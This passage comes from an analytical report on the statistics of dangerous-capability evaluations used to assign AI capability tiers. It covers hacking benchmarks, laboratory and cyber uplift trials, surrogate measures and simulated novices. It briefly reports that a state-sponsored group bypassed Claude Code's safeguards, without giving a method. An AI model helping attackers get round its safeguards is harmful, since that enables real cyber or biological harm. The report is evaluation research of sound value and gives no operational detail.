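The best check on all these choices would be for two organisations to run the same test on the same model without seeing each other's results. Published studies of this kind are hard to find for hacking tests. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published one set of results, so readers can't tell how much their results would have differed if they had worked separately.

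Several groups have run ExploitBench, but their results can't be properly compared. OpenAI used its own infrastructure and a different number of attempts from Lee and Brumley. Lee and Brumley counted 18 complete exploits for Mythos Preview, close to the average of 20 that AISI and CAISI give for the most capable models. That average covers more than one model, so the closeness of the two figures isn't evidence that the evaluators agree on any one model.

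GPT-5.5 produced its only complete exploit for Lee and Brumley after they switched to OpenAI's coding software. This may be a better guide to what would happen if two teams ran the same test, because teams that each choose their own software will probably get different results at least as often as one team that changes its software.

Outside hacking, two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 can be roughly compared. Forlini reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave a score of 98.6%, while the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, measured 99.9% with the more powerful software. These scores differ by 1.3 points, far less than the 37 points between the foundation's own two configurations. This is only one case, and two scores close to 100% can't differ by much.

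Two institutes could find out where their differences come from by testing a model in three stages:

1. Each institute runs the test with its own settings.
2. Both run it again with one shared set of settings.
3. Each grades the other's transcripts.

If the gap closes once the settings match, the difference in configuration probably caused it. If the institutes disagree about the transcripts, grading is at least part of the problem. Any remaining gap too large to be chance must come from choices that neither institute wrote down. With 50 attempts per institute at each of the first two stages, even a difference of 20 percentage points could be chance, so the comparison would need either many short tasks or a large budget.

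### The chance of getting the same tier twice

Error in a score matters to a developer assigning a tier only if it could change the tier. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it scores 50% or more. The table shows how often two equivalent tests would lead to the same tier, assuming that every task is independent and equally hard for the model.

| Model's true success rate | Two tests of 20 tasks | Two tests of 200 tasks |
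|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 40% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 45% | 52% | 84% |
| 50% | 52% | 50% |

If the cut score is 50%, a model with a true success rate of 45% has a 41% chance of reaching it on a test with 20 tasks, because it needs only ten successes. When the test is repeated, the probability that the model passes both times or fails both times is 0.41² + 0.59², or about 52%, which is little better than a coin toss. On a test with 200 tasks, the model has only a 9% chance of reaching the cut score, and the probability that the two results agree rises to 84%.

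Two tests can agree and both be wrong. Both of the shorter tests would correctly place this model below the cut score 35% of the time, and 17% of the time both would wrongly place it above. Even 200 tasks don't help when a model is exactly at the cut score. Every test is unreliable for models within some range of the cut score, and adding tasks narrows that range but doesn't eliminate it.

Real tests are less reliable than the table suggests if they contain groups of similar tasks. Results from 200 tasks built from 20 similar programs could vary more like results from 20 tasks than from 200. AISI's expert-level set has about 21 tasks, which is close to the size of the smaller test. That is enough to distinguish a model at 20% from one at 70%, but not to tell whether a model five points from a cut score is above or below it.

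### How many attempts to make

Most evaluators set the number of attempts in advance and use the same number for every task. This wastes attempts on tasks that a model always solves or always fails, and may leave too few for tasks where the result is uncertain. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that determines during the test when to stop making attempts.

After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval for single tasks and for groups of tasks. This is the range that contains the AI model's true success rate with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. In the version Pilditch tested, the probability is 97%, and sampling stops when the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It can also stop if the interval has almost stopped shrinking. Otherwise, the test continues to its planned end.

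Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because the next attempt might have been the first success. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so the actual interval must be less than 1 percentage point wide. In a simple calculation that assumes every success rate is equally likely at the start, a model that failed every attempt would meet the ordinary limit after about 80 attempts and the stricter one after about 420.

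Pilditch tried optstop on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. Every test ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped, so he could compare the partial result with the full one. Stopping early would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and the partial and full scores differed by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

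These savings may not carry over to hacking tests. Pilditch used mathematics and science questions and writing tasks, which take few resources to repeat. Ten attempts at each of 200 questions is also a large plan, and AISI acknowledges that a smaller one would leave less to save. None of the nine combinations had a success rate low enough to trigger the safeguard for rare successes, though Pilditch checked that safeguard separately.

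To assign a tier, an evaluator could continue testing a model until its interval no longer includes the cut score, with a maximum number of attempts for models that are too close to call. This suits the purpose somewhat better than aiming for a fixed width, because the width needed depends on how far the model is from the cut score. If the cut score is 50%, an evaluator can stop once the interval runs from 5% to 25%, even though it is 20 points wide. A model at 49% might need an interval much narrower than 5 points.

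Even optstop's ordinary limit, a 97% interval less than 5 points wide, is impractical on a long cyber range, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time would need roughly 1,600 attempts to reach it. The tool is useful in practice because the money it saves on short tasks can pay for more attempts on the range. Raising the number of attempts from 10 to 30 would narrow the 95% interval for a success rate of 30% from 11–60% to about 17–48%. If a model has failed all ten attempts, another 20 failures would lower its highest plausible success rate from 26% to just under 10%.

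## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Repeating a test gives a better estimate of what a model can do by itself, but several thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1, concern what a person can do with the model's help. A model that can correctly describe every step of a laboratory procedure may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask, can't spot a wrong answer or has never worked in a lab. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people.

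### How an uplift trial works

Nobody can observe uplift in a single person, because someone who has attempted a task with a model can't then attempt it for the first time without one. Researchers therefore compare the success rates of two groups, one with a model and one without. If participants chose their own group, the most confident might all choose the model, and they might have done better anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as patience. Any difference in success then comes from either the model or chance, and a statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. This reasoning assumes that the groups don't influence each other and that everyone in the model group gets the same treatment.

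*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people worked in a laboratory run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They used harmless materials for five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

A trial should recruit people who resemble those who might misuse the model. Active Site accepted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, although half of the participants came from biological fields. The control group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and could read online forums but not post questions. Firewalls blocked AI tools, email and messaging. The other group had the same internet access plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind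 and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped people who already had the internet. The measured uplift would probably have been larger if the control group had been limited to a library.

The researchers also have to choose the endpoint, the result that decides the trial, before they see any data, so that they can't pick whichever of several results looks best. Active Site's endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

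Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, but the people who grade their work don't need to. Two couriers collected the samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples before grading. Hong and colleagues also wrote their analysis program before they learned who was in which group. Their main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Excluding them could have made the groups unequal again, for instance if people without AI were more likely to give up.

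### What eight weeks in the laboratory showed

The models didn't raise the completion rate. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The results for the separate tasks were more mixed:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
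| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The largest difference was in growing cells, where people with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, which by convention requires that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant, with 80% succeeding with AI and 63% without. This is weaker evidence than it seems because it leaves out the dropouts. Hong and colleagues also tested four separate tasks, and four independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

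After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group than in the control group. AI apparently helped people start and get further, but rarely helped them finish within eight weeks.

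This was partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the control group but ordered the correct ones at about the same rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells more clearly than text does.

### How many people a trial needs

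Rare successes make a trial expensive. Suppose 5% of people succeed without a model, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 15%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real. With the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 138.

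The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much chance affects the two success rates, and the calculation divides by the last term, the square of the difference to be detected. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 432 people per group, because halving the difference cuts its square to a quarter. Even the smaller trial, with 276 people, would take about 43,000 participant-hours in a laboratory if each person attended 39 four-hour sessions.

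Active Site planned for about 75 people per group because its pilot suggested success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Outside forecasters expected 12% and 27%. The actual rate in the control group was below 7%, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise to 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17%.

### What an insignificant result means

An insignificant result means that chance could easily explain the difference, but the model may still help people. A trial with 75 people per group and the two-sided test above would miss a real rise from 5% to 15% almost half the time. In those cases, reporting "no significant uplift" as "no uplift" would be a serious error.

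In Active Site's trial, the completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This interval is more informative than the finding of no significant difference. It is fairly strong evidence against a 10-point gain for these people, with these models, in eight weeks. But it doesn't rule out a doubling of the completion rate, from about 7% to 14%, which would mean about 70 more successes if a thousand people attempted the same work.

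To show with a trial that a model is below a threshold, a developer should first state the largest uplift it would accept, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and the true success rate is 5% in both groups. The developer would need about 235 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger uplift with 95% confidence. A small trial can't meet this standard. If the developer instead treated a statistically insignificant result as evidence of safety, a smaller trial would make the model more likely to pass.

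### RAND's hacking trial

AISI commissioned a similar trial in hacking from RAND, an American research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part, half of them with access to AI (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, taking over operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and included three complete attack chains.

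In every skill group, AI generally made no significant difference to how many participants completed whole chains. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have since solved the same challenges. When participants fail both with and without AI, a trial can't distinguish a model that gives no help from one that helps a lot but not quite enough.

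The 18-point gain may establish little. If 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and their completion rates were 48% and 30%, a rough calculation gives a 95% interval for the gain of about −3 to +39 points. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain because it combines the errors of two estimates. If the technical group was about the same size, the 13-point gap between the two gains would have a margin of error of roughly 30 points, so the trial is only weak evidence that novices benefit more.

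Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. These figures also compare only the people who finished, who aren't a random sample of the participants. If AI helps some weaker participants finish, but slowly, the comparison will understate how much it speeds up everyone else.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", in which AI gives people enough basic skill or motivation to continue. Active Site found a similar pattern in a quite different field, which makes the interpretation more plausible. But early questions are presumably easier, and a gain is easier to detect where more people succeed.

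Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The models therefore had at least some safeguards on, so the trial may underestimate the uplift that matters for a capability tier.

### Why the computer-based biology study found more

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked on the study with SecureBio. They gave 57 biology novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it.

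Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%, so accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half.

The most important difference from Active Site's trial is probably the kind of work involved. On a computer, a participant can simply submit the model's answer. In a multiple-choice test of molecular biology, models working alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%, so participants could have done better by copying more. In the laboratory, participants still have to do the physical work themselves, such as keeping cells alive. Active Site's endpoint also required success at three tasks, so a participant who got better at growing cells but couldn't assemble the DNA would still miss it.

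Some participants in the Scale AI study also had experience in testing or prompting language models, whereas Active Site gave its participants a four-hour introduction. Active Site's small sample can't easily explain the whole difference, because the upper end of its interval for a typical laboratory task is 2.62, well below three and a half. The comparison is only approximate, since the success rate on a task that 55% of people complete without help can't even double.

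The exception was a long virology problem, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, an insignificant difference. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other problems may have come from finding the right information, and giving the control group better sources would have reduced it.

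Only the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who did the coding problems, were randomly assigned. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI on the remaining six benchmarks. Alternating controls for differences between people, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices had up to 90 minutes on the virology test, where they scored 28% against the experts' 22%.

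### Anthropic's planning trials

Developers had used much smaller trials to help assign tiers. In 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues note that the uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

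Grading a plan on a scale captures more than recording success or failure, so a trial that does this can use fewer people. But with ten people per group, it has 80% power only for differences of at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a threefold gain. In a trial of this size, the control group averages 20 points out of 100 and the model group 50, with a standard deviation of 15 in each. The model group did 2.5 times as well, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 4.1, so the trial can't settle whether the true gain is above or below the threshold.

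Anthropic has since run a virology trial. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of third-party notes, reports that people helped by Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those helped by Claude Opus 4.6. It makes sense to count critical mistakes as well as report an average score, since a single one could ruin an otherwise good plan.

### Problems that larger trials don't solve

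More participants would make these estimates more precise, but many of the difficulties lie elsewhere. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. They describe nine problems, for which the practitioners suggested partial remedies:

| Problem | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some routes to harm | Shared libraries of tasks, with scores for each part |
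| Everyday software contains AI, so "without AI" is hard to define | Common rules for control groups |
| Real attackers don't volunteer, and experts are expensive | Studies of phased product launches, pilots with AI agents |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Measuring skill, training everyone, balancing the groups |
| The model changes during the trial | Fixed versions that developers keep available |
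| Control participants use AI, or participants share tips | Blocked websites, separate groups, an amnesty for rule-breakers |
| Participants know which group they are in | Further analysis after the trial, blinded graders |
| Reports omit important details | Fuller reports for approved readers, advisory boards |
| Results are hard to apply to later models | Stated baselines, evidence from several studies |

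The problem most specific to AI is that the model can change during a study. One practitioner preparing a hacking study noticed that a model had begun to refuse far more requests although its name had stayed the same. If a change affects everyone with access at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of models. Active Site's participants received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, so the trial provides little evidence of what GPT-5 could have done over eight weeks. A developer testing its own model can avoid this problem by freezing the version.

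Contamination, in which control participants secretly use AI, makes uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 5% to 15%, and a fifth of the control group also uses it and benefits fully. The control group's success rate rises to 7%, the measured gain falls from 10 points to 8, and the number of people needed per group to detect the gain rises from 138 to 237. In Active Site's trial, only 4 of the 76 control participants admitted using AI, each in at most a quarter of sessions, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. A bonus for success encourages participants to try as hard as a real attacker would, but it can also worsen contamination by giving the control group a reason to cheat.

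Participants' skill with AI is harder to deal with because the right level depends on the trial's purpose. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift at first but succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. A trial with today's novices estimates how much they gain now, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people could do with it over the next few years. Training participants would bring the trial closer to estimating that. Encouraging them to use AI more might not, since Hong and colleagues found no significant link between heavier use and success in growing cells.

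An average can also hide a large effect on the few people who matter most. If a model makes no difference to 95 of 100 participants but lets the other five succeed where they would have failed, the average uplift is only 5 percentage points. If those five resemble the people who would seriously attempt an attack, the average greatly understates the danger. Students paid by the hour are also a poor substitute for a criminal willing to spend a year on one target.

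Finally, trials take too long to inform most release decisions. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and its report came out in late May, after Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners.

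## Replacing one-off trials with measures that can be repeated

One of the main findings of RAND's hacking trial was that almost none of the participants completed the harder attack chains, with or without AI. That finding was already out of date when RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND presents this result as what AI could do in April. But the trial's last participants had finished in January and Opus 4.6 came out in February, so the finding stayed current for about a month.

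The trial's numbers are still correct for the people and models it tested, but they are a poor guide to newer models. They may also have understated what the older models could do. Participants had up to eight hours and used the models as chatbots, whereas the retest used Claude Code, which runs commands itself. The retest changed both the models and the way they worked. Running the trial's models as agents would show how much each change contributed.

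The retest also didn't include any novices, though RAND concludes that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is a small extrapolation, since the prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Still, the researchers stepped in when a process hung, which a novice might not have known how to do. One model also used progress that a different model had made on the same target, so at least one run didn't start from a clean system. RAND treats this as a warning about attackers who build on each other's work, but it also made the run faster and cheaper than a fresh attempt would have been.

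The $20 result is meaningful only because RAND already knew how badly people did without an agent. Reusing the results from the expensive half of an experiment and repeating only the cheap half is attractive, provided that the cheap measurement is a good proxy for the outcome of interest.

### The condition a surrogate has to meet

Medicine has long dealt with this problem. A trial that waits to see which patients die can take years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, something they can measure sooner, such as blood pressure. Suppose heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats die more often than other survivors. A drug that suppresses the irregular beats would look promising, but it could also harm the heart in another way, and more patients could die even as their heartbeats improved. Heartbeat would then be a misleading measure of whether the drug saves lives, even though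 it is linked to survival.

Medical statisticians therefore look at many trials together and check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved survival more. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this condition to AI products, with each new version in the role of a treatment. For capability tiers, let *S* be the change in test score from an older model to a newer one, and *Y* the change in people's success rate. (*Y* can be negative, which is one reason why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term.) The strength of the surrogate is then

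*R*² = Cov(*S*, *Y*)² / (Var(*S*) × Var(*Y*)),

calculated across models. At 1, the change in score predicts the change in people's success perfectly, and at 0 a straight-line prediction from the score is useless.

A correlation over several years of AI progress is weak evidence that a test meets this condition. Schultzberg constructs two groups of product changes in which the test has no predictive value within either group, then pools them and gets an *R*² of 0.81. The same mistake is easy to make in AI research. Chatbots from 2024 score low and may help people little, while agents from 2026 score high and may help a lot. Pooling them would produce a strong correlation even if a developer could not use the scores to predict which of two agents helps people more. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that models with similar capability scores can behave differently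 enough to produce different outcomes for users.

In biology, the quality of a written protocol may be a misleading surrogate for success in the laboratory. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that an essential component is missing. It also checked the scores by having some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory. This is more validation than most tests receive, but it presumably shows only that trained people can follow a good protocol. In Active Site's trial, where novices did the laboratory work themselves, AI raised the odds of producing a virus by a factor of only about 1.6, which could easily be due to chance.

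The two studies used different people, models and tasks, and the laboratory estimate is imprecise, so they don't prove that protocol scores fail as a surrogate. But developers have no good evidence that a fourfold gain on paper means a fourfold gain in the laboratory.

Noise makes good surrogates hard to recognise. Schultzberg shows that the observed *R*² is roughly the true one multiplied by the reliability of each measurement, meaning the share of the variation between versions that is real. In his example, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 reduce a true *R*² of 0.6 to 0.24. Uplift trials could easily be this noisy. With 75 people per group and success rates near 10%, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 percentage points. If the true uplift of different models varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, only about half of the variation between trials is real. Schultzberg can correct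 for this by subtracting the known noise, but his simulations use 100 to 400 past comparisons, far more than uplift research has produced.

A surrogate can be measured precisely and still predict the real outcome poorly. Schultzberg asked an AI model to rate how clearly news headlines told readers what they would get, then compared the ratings with clicks in 183 randomised tests. Both measurements were fairly reliable, but the corrected *R*² was only 0.023, and his decision rule sent every headline to a live experiment.

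### Keeping the control group

One substitute is to reuse the results of a trial's control group as the baseline for each new model. Researchers would then only need to recruit people to work with the new model. For the trial described earlier, which needed 138 people per group, this would halve the number of new participants.

If researchers reuse a stored control group, its chance error affects every later comparison. In Active Site's control group, 5 of 76 people completed the core tasks. This leaves a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points either way, however many people the researchers recruit for the next model. If those 76 people happened to do unusually well, every later model will look less helpful than it is. With a new control group for each trial, the chance errors would differ and tend to cancel out over several trials.

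The comparison is also not randomized, so people recruited in 2027 may differ from those recruited in 2025. They will probably be more used to AI, and the ordinary internet will contain more of it. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that even the same people would perform differently six months later. These changes would make it hard to tell how much of a gain came from the new model.

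For a tier with a fixed baseline, however, a developer needs an old control group. OpenAI compares biological uplift with the tools of 2021, so stored results from that year would save researchers from trying to recreate its conditions. Those results would be of little use for estimating the marginal harm of releasing a model today.

Competitions instead compare the model with a fresh group of motivated people attempting the same new problems. Anthropic enters Claude in hacking contests that range from beginner-friendly events for high-school students to expert events with large prizes. These contests don't show how much the human competitors would improve with the model's help, so a better placing is another change in *S* without a matching measurement of *Y*.

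### Linking tests with anchor tasks

Anchor tasks stay the same from one version of a test to the next, so scores remain comparable when developers replace a test that is no longer useful. They let a tester estimate how much of a change in score comes from the model and how much from the new questions.

Suppose an older model solves 50% of the anchors and a newer one solves 70%. The newer model also solves 60% of a set of new tasks that the older model never attempted.

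1. Convert the anchor scores to odds. They are 1 for the older model and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 for the newer one.
2. Convert the newer model's score on the new tasks in the same way, which gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.
3. Divide 1.5 by 2.33 to estimate the older model's odds on the new tasks. The result is 0.64, or a success rate of about 39%.

This assumes that the newer model's advantage, measured in odds, is the same on every task. That is questionable for AI, because a model can improve at one class of software flaw but not another. The anchors therefore need to cover the same mix of skills as the whole test.

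Anchors also have to stay secret. If the newer model had memorised some anchors and would otherwise have solved only 60%, the correct estimate for the older model would be 50%, not 39%. The leak would make the new tasks look harder than they are. Testers also need to include some anchors that no current model can solve, because those that every model solves don't help. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* shows that this can work. The company kept a set of private challenges that earlier models could not solve under its testing limits, and recent models have begun to solve some of them.

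Anchors keep *S* on one scale, so researchers can compare *S* with *Y* over several generations of models. But anchors can't show whether that scale is related to what people achieve.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI's cyber time horizons express a model's ability in human working time, which is easier to interpret than a percentage score on a changing test. AISI first determines how long an expert would need for each hacking task, using timed human attempts for more than a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then gives each model up to 2.5 million tokens per task and calculates how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

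The method comes from METR, which fits a curve of this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × 0.25^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of *h* when *β* is 1. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To measure the pace of progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. It estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a new trend, partly because both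 models were near the limit of what the test could measure.

Progress may have accelerated less than the two estimates suggest. The earlier trend starts in early 2023, and the later one with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. AISI had also described its 8-month estimate as an upper bound.

Independent estimates of AI hacking ability agree more on how fast it is improving than on how high it is. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five sets of hacking tasks and found a doubling time of about 5 months for the length of task that models can complete. Lyptus Research tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But Peters estimated that the best model in mid-2025 could complete half of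 the tasks that take people 6 minutes, while AISI put this 50% horizon at over an hour. Peters later agreed that his estimates of human time could explain much of why his horizons were so low, because he had used the fastest team's time in hacking contests.

If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every horizon will be too short by that factor, but the doubling time won't change. Time horizons are therefore better suited to measuring progress than to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold in hours. A tenfold disagreement about a model's horizon amounts to about 16 months of progress at AISI's later rate.

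AISI's own tests also sometimes place the same model at different levels. One open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. On its cyber ranges, the model performed only about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out three months before Opus 4.6. If one automated test doesn't fully predict another, there is even less reason to assume that it predicts what people can do with a model.

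A model's time horizon comes close to measuring the outcome of interest when the concern is an agent working alone on tasks like those in the test. But nobody has shown that doubling the horizon raises the success of people working with the model by a predictable amount.

### Models in place of novices

Researchers can also avoid recruiting people by having one model play the novice while another gives advice. They can then repeat the conversation thousands of times with different models as the adviser. They still need a way to determine what following the advice would achieve, which is relatively easy for tasks done on a computer and very hard for laboratory work.

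In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones on an ordinary task, customer service for an online shop. The assistant was always GPT-4o, but changing the model that played the customer moved the assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A difference of this size could hide an improvement between two generations of assistant, or be mistaken for one.

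They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt 18 of the tasks. On the hardest tasks, where the assistant had failed all five attempts with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded 39% of the time with the Americans.

The first gap probably overstates the problem. A task with a true success rate of 20% will produce five failures in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks labelled 0% likely had a true success rate above that. Each level also had only three tasks. But a 0% success rate with simulated novices would still be poor evidence against uplift, since real people may explain themselves differently, notice a mistake or try something else.

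The simulation's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for American speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). Researchers who want to simulate a would-be attacker have no comparable measurements of how real attackers talk to a model. They also have to make a model that knows a good deal of biology or hacking act as though it didn't.

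*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) raises the more basic objection that an experiment on simulated users is really an observational study. A model playing a person has to fill in unspecified traits, such as education or income, and these may differ depending on which assistant it is talking to. If the better assistant gets a more educated simulated user, the researcher loses the main benefit of random assignment. The paper tries to correct for this by asking the simulated users about their traits and adjusting the results, as researchers do in observational studies.

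Simulated novices could help find confusing instructions or choose tasks before a trial. They don't meet the condition for replacing the trial, and a company would have to run human trials with several models before it could show that they did.

Automated tests in general have a similar problem, because testers usually reach a model through a programming interface, while a novice is likely to use a chat window. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that scores from one don't reliably carry over to the other.

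### Standing panels

A developer could instead test the same small group of people with each new model. Comparing each person's results across models removes much of the effect of differences between people.

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation between two models. With separate groups they need about 63 people in each, or 126 in total. If the same people use both models, and their scores with the two have a correlation of 0.6 (an illustrative figure), about 25 people are enough:

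(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (1 − 0.6) / 0.5² ≈ 25.

The main difficulty is that panel members learn. Anyone who attended all of Active Site's sessions had spent 156 hours in a laboratory by the end and was no longer a novice. People also get better at using AI, which would make each new model look more helpful than the last. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the old and new models in the same period, on different but equally difficult tasks, with half of the panel starting with each model. They can also replace some of the members each time. This all depends on the developer keeping a fixed version of the old model available.

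A panel measures what people achieve, so its results require much less extrapolation than those of a purely automated test. But 25 people are too few to measure rare successes, so researchers would have to score partial progress or the quality of a plan instead. Partial progress is also a surrogate and may not predict eventual success, though it is closer to that outcome than an automated test score is.

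### Records of real misuse

Reports of actual attacks give the most direct evidence of the harm that the tiers are supposed to prevent, and they can include attackers whom a volunteer trial could not recruit. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed Claude Code's safeguards, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*.

These records have serious problems as a repeatable measure. They become available only after release, so developers can't use them to decide a new model's tier. The number of known cases depends on how many people use a model, how good its safeguards are and how hard the developer looks. A company that doubles its monitoring staff may find twice as many cases even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed. The most capable attackers are also the least likely to appear in the records.

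Existing security data doesn't fill the gap. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the security company Mandiant's figures on how long intruders stay undetected in a network as a rough indication of how long attackers persist, but warns that the data was not designed to capture misuse of AI.

Records of misuse are more useful for checking the other measures afterwards. If a model's tests suggested that it would help novices but not experts, investigators could check which kind of user appeared in the recorded cases. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers and security analysts build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse with malicious activity. For this purpose, the database would have to record the model version and what the attacker could do without AI, which an investigator often won't know.

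### Whether human trials are still needed

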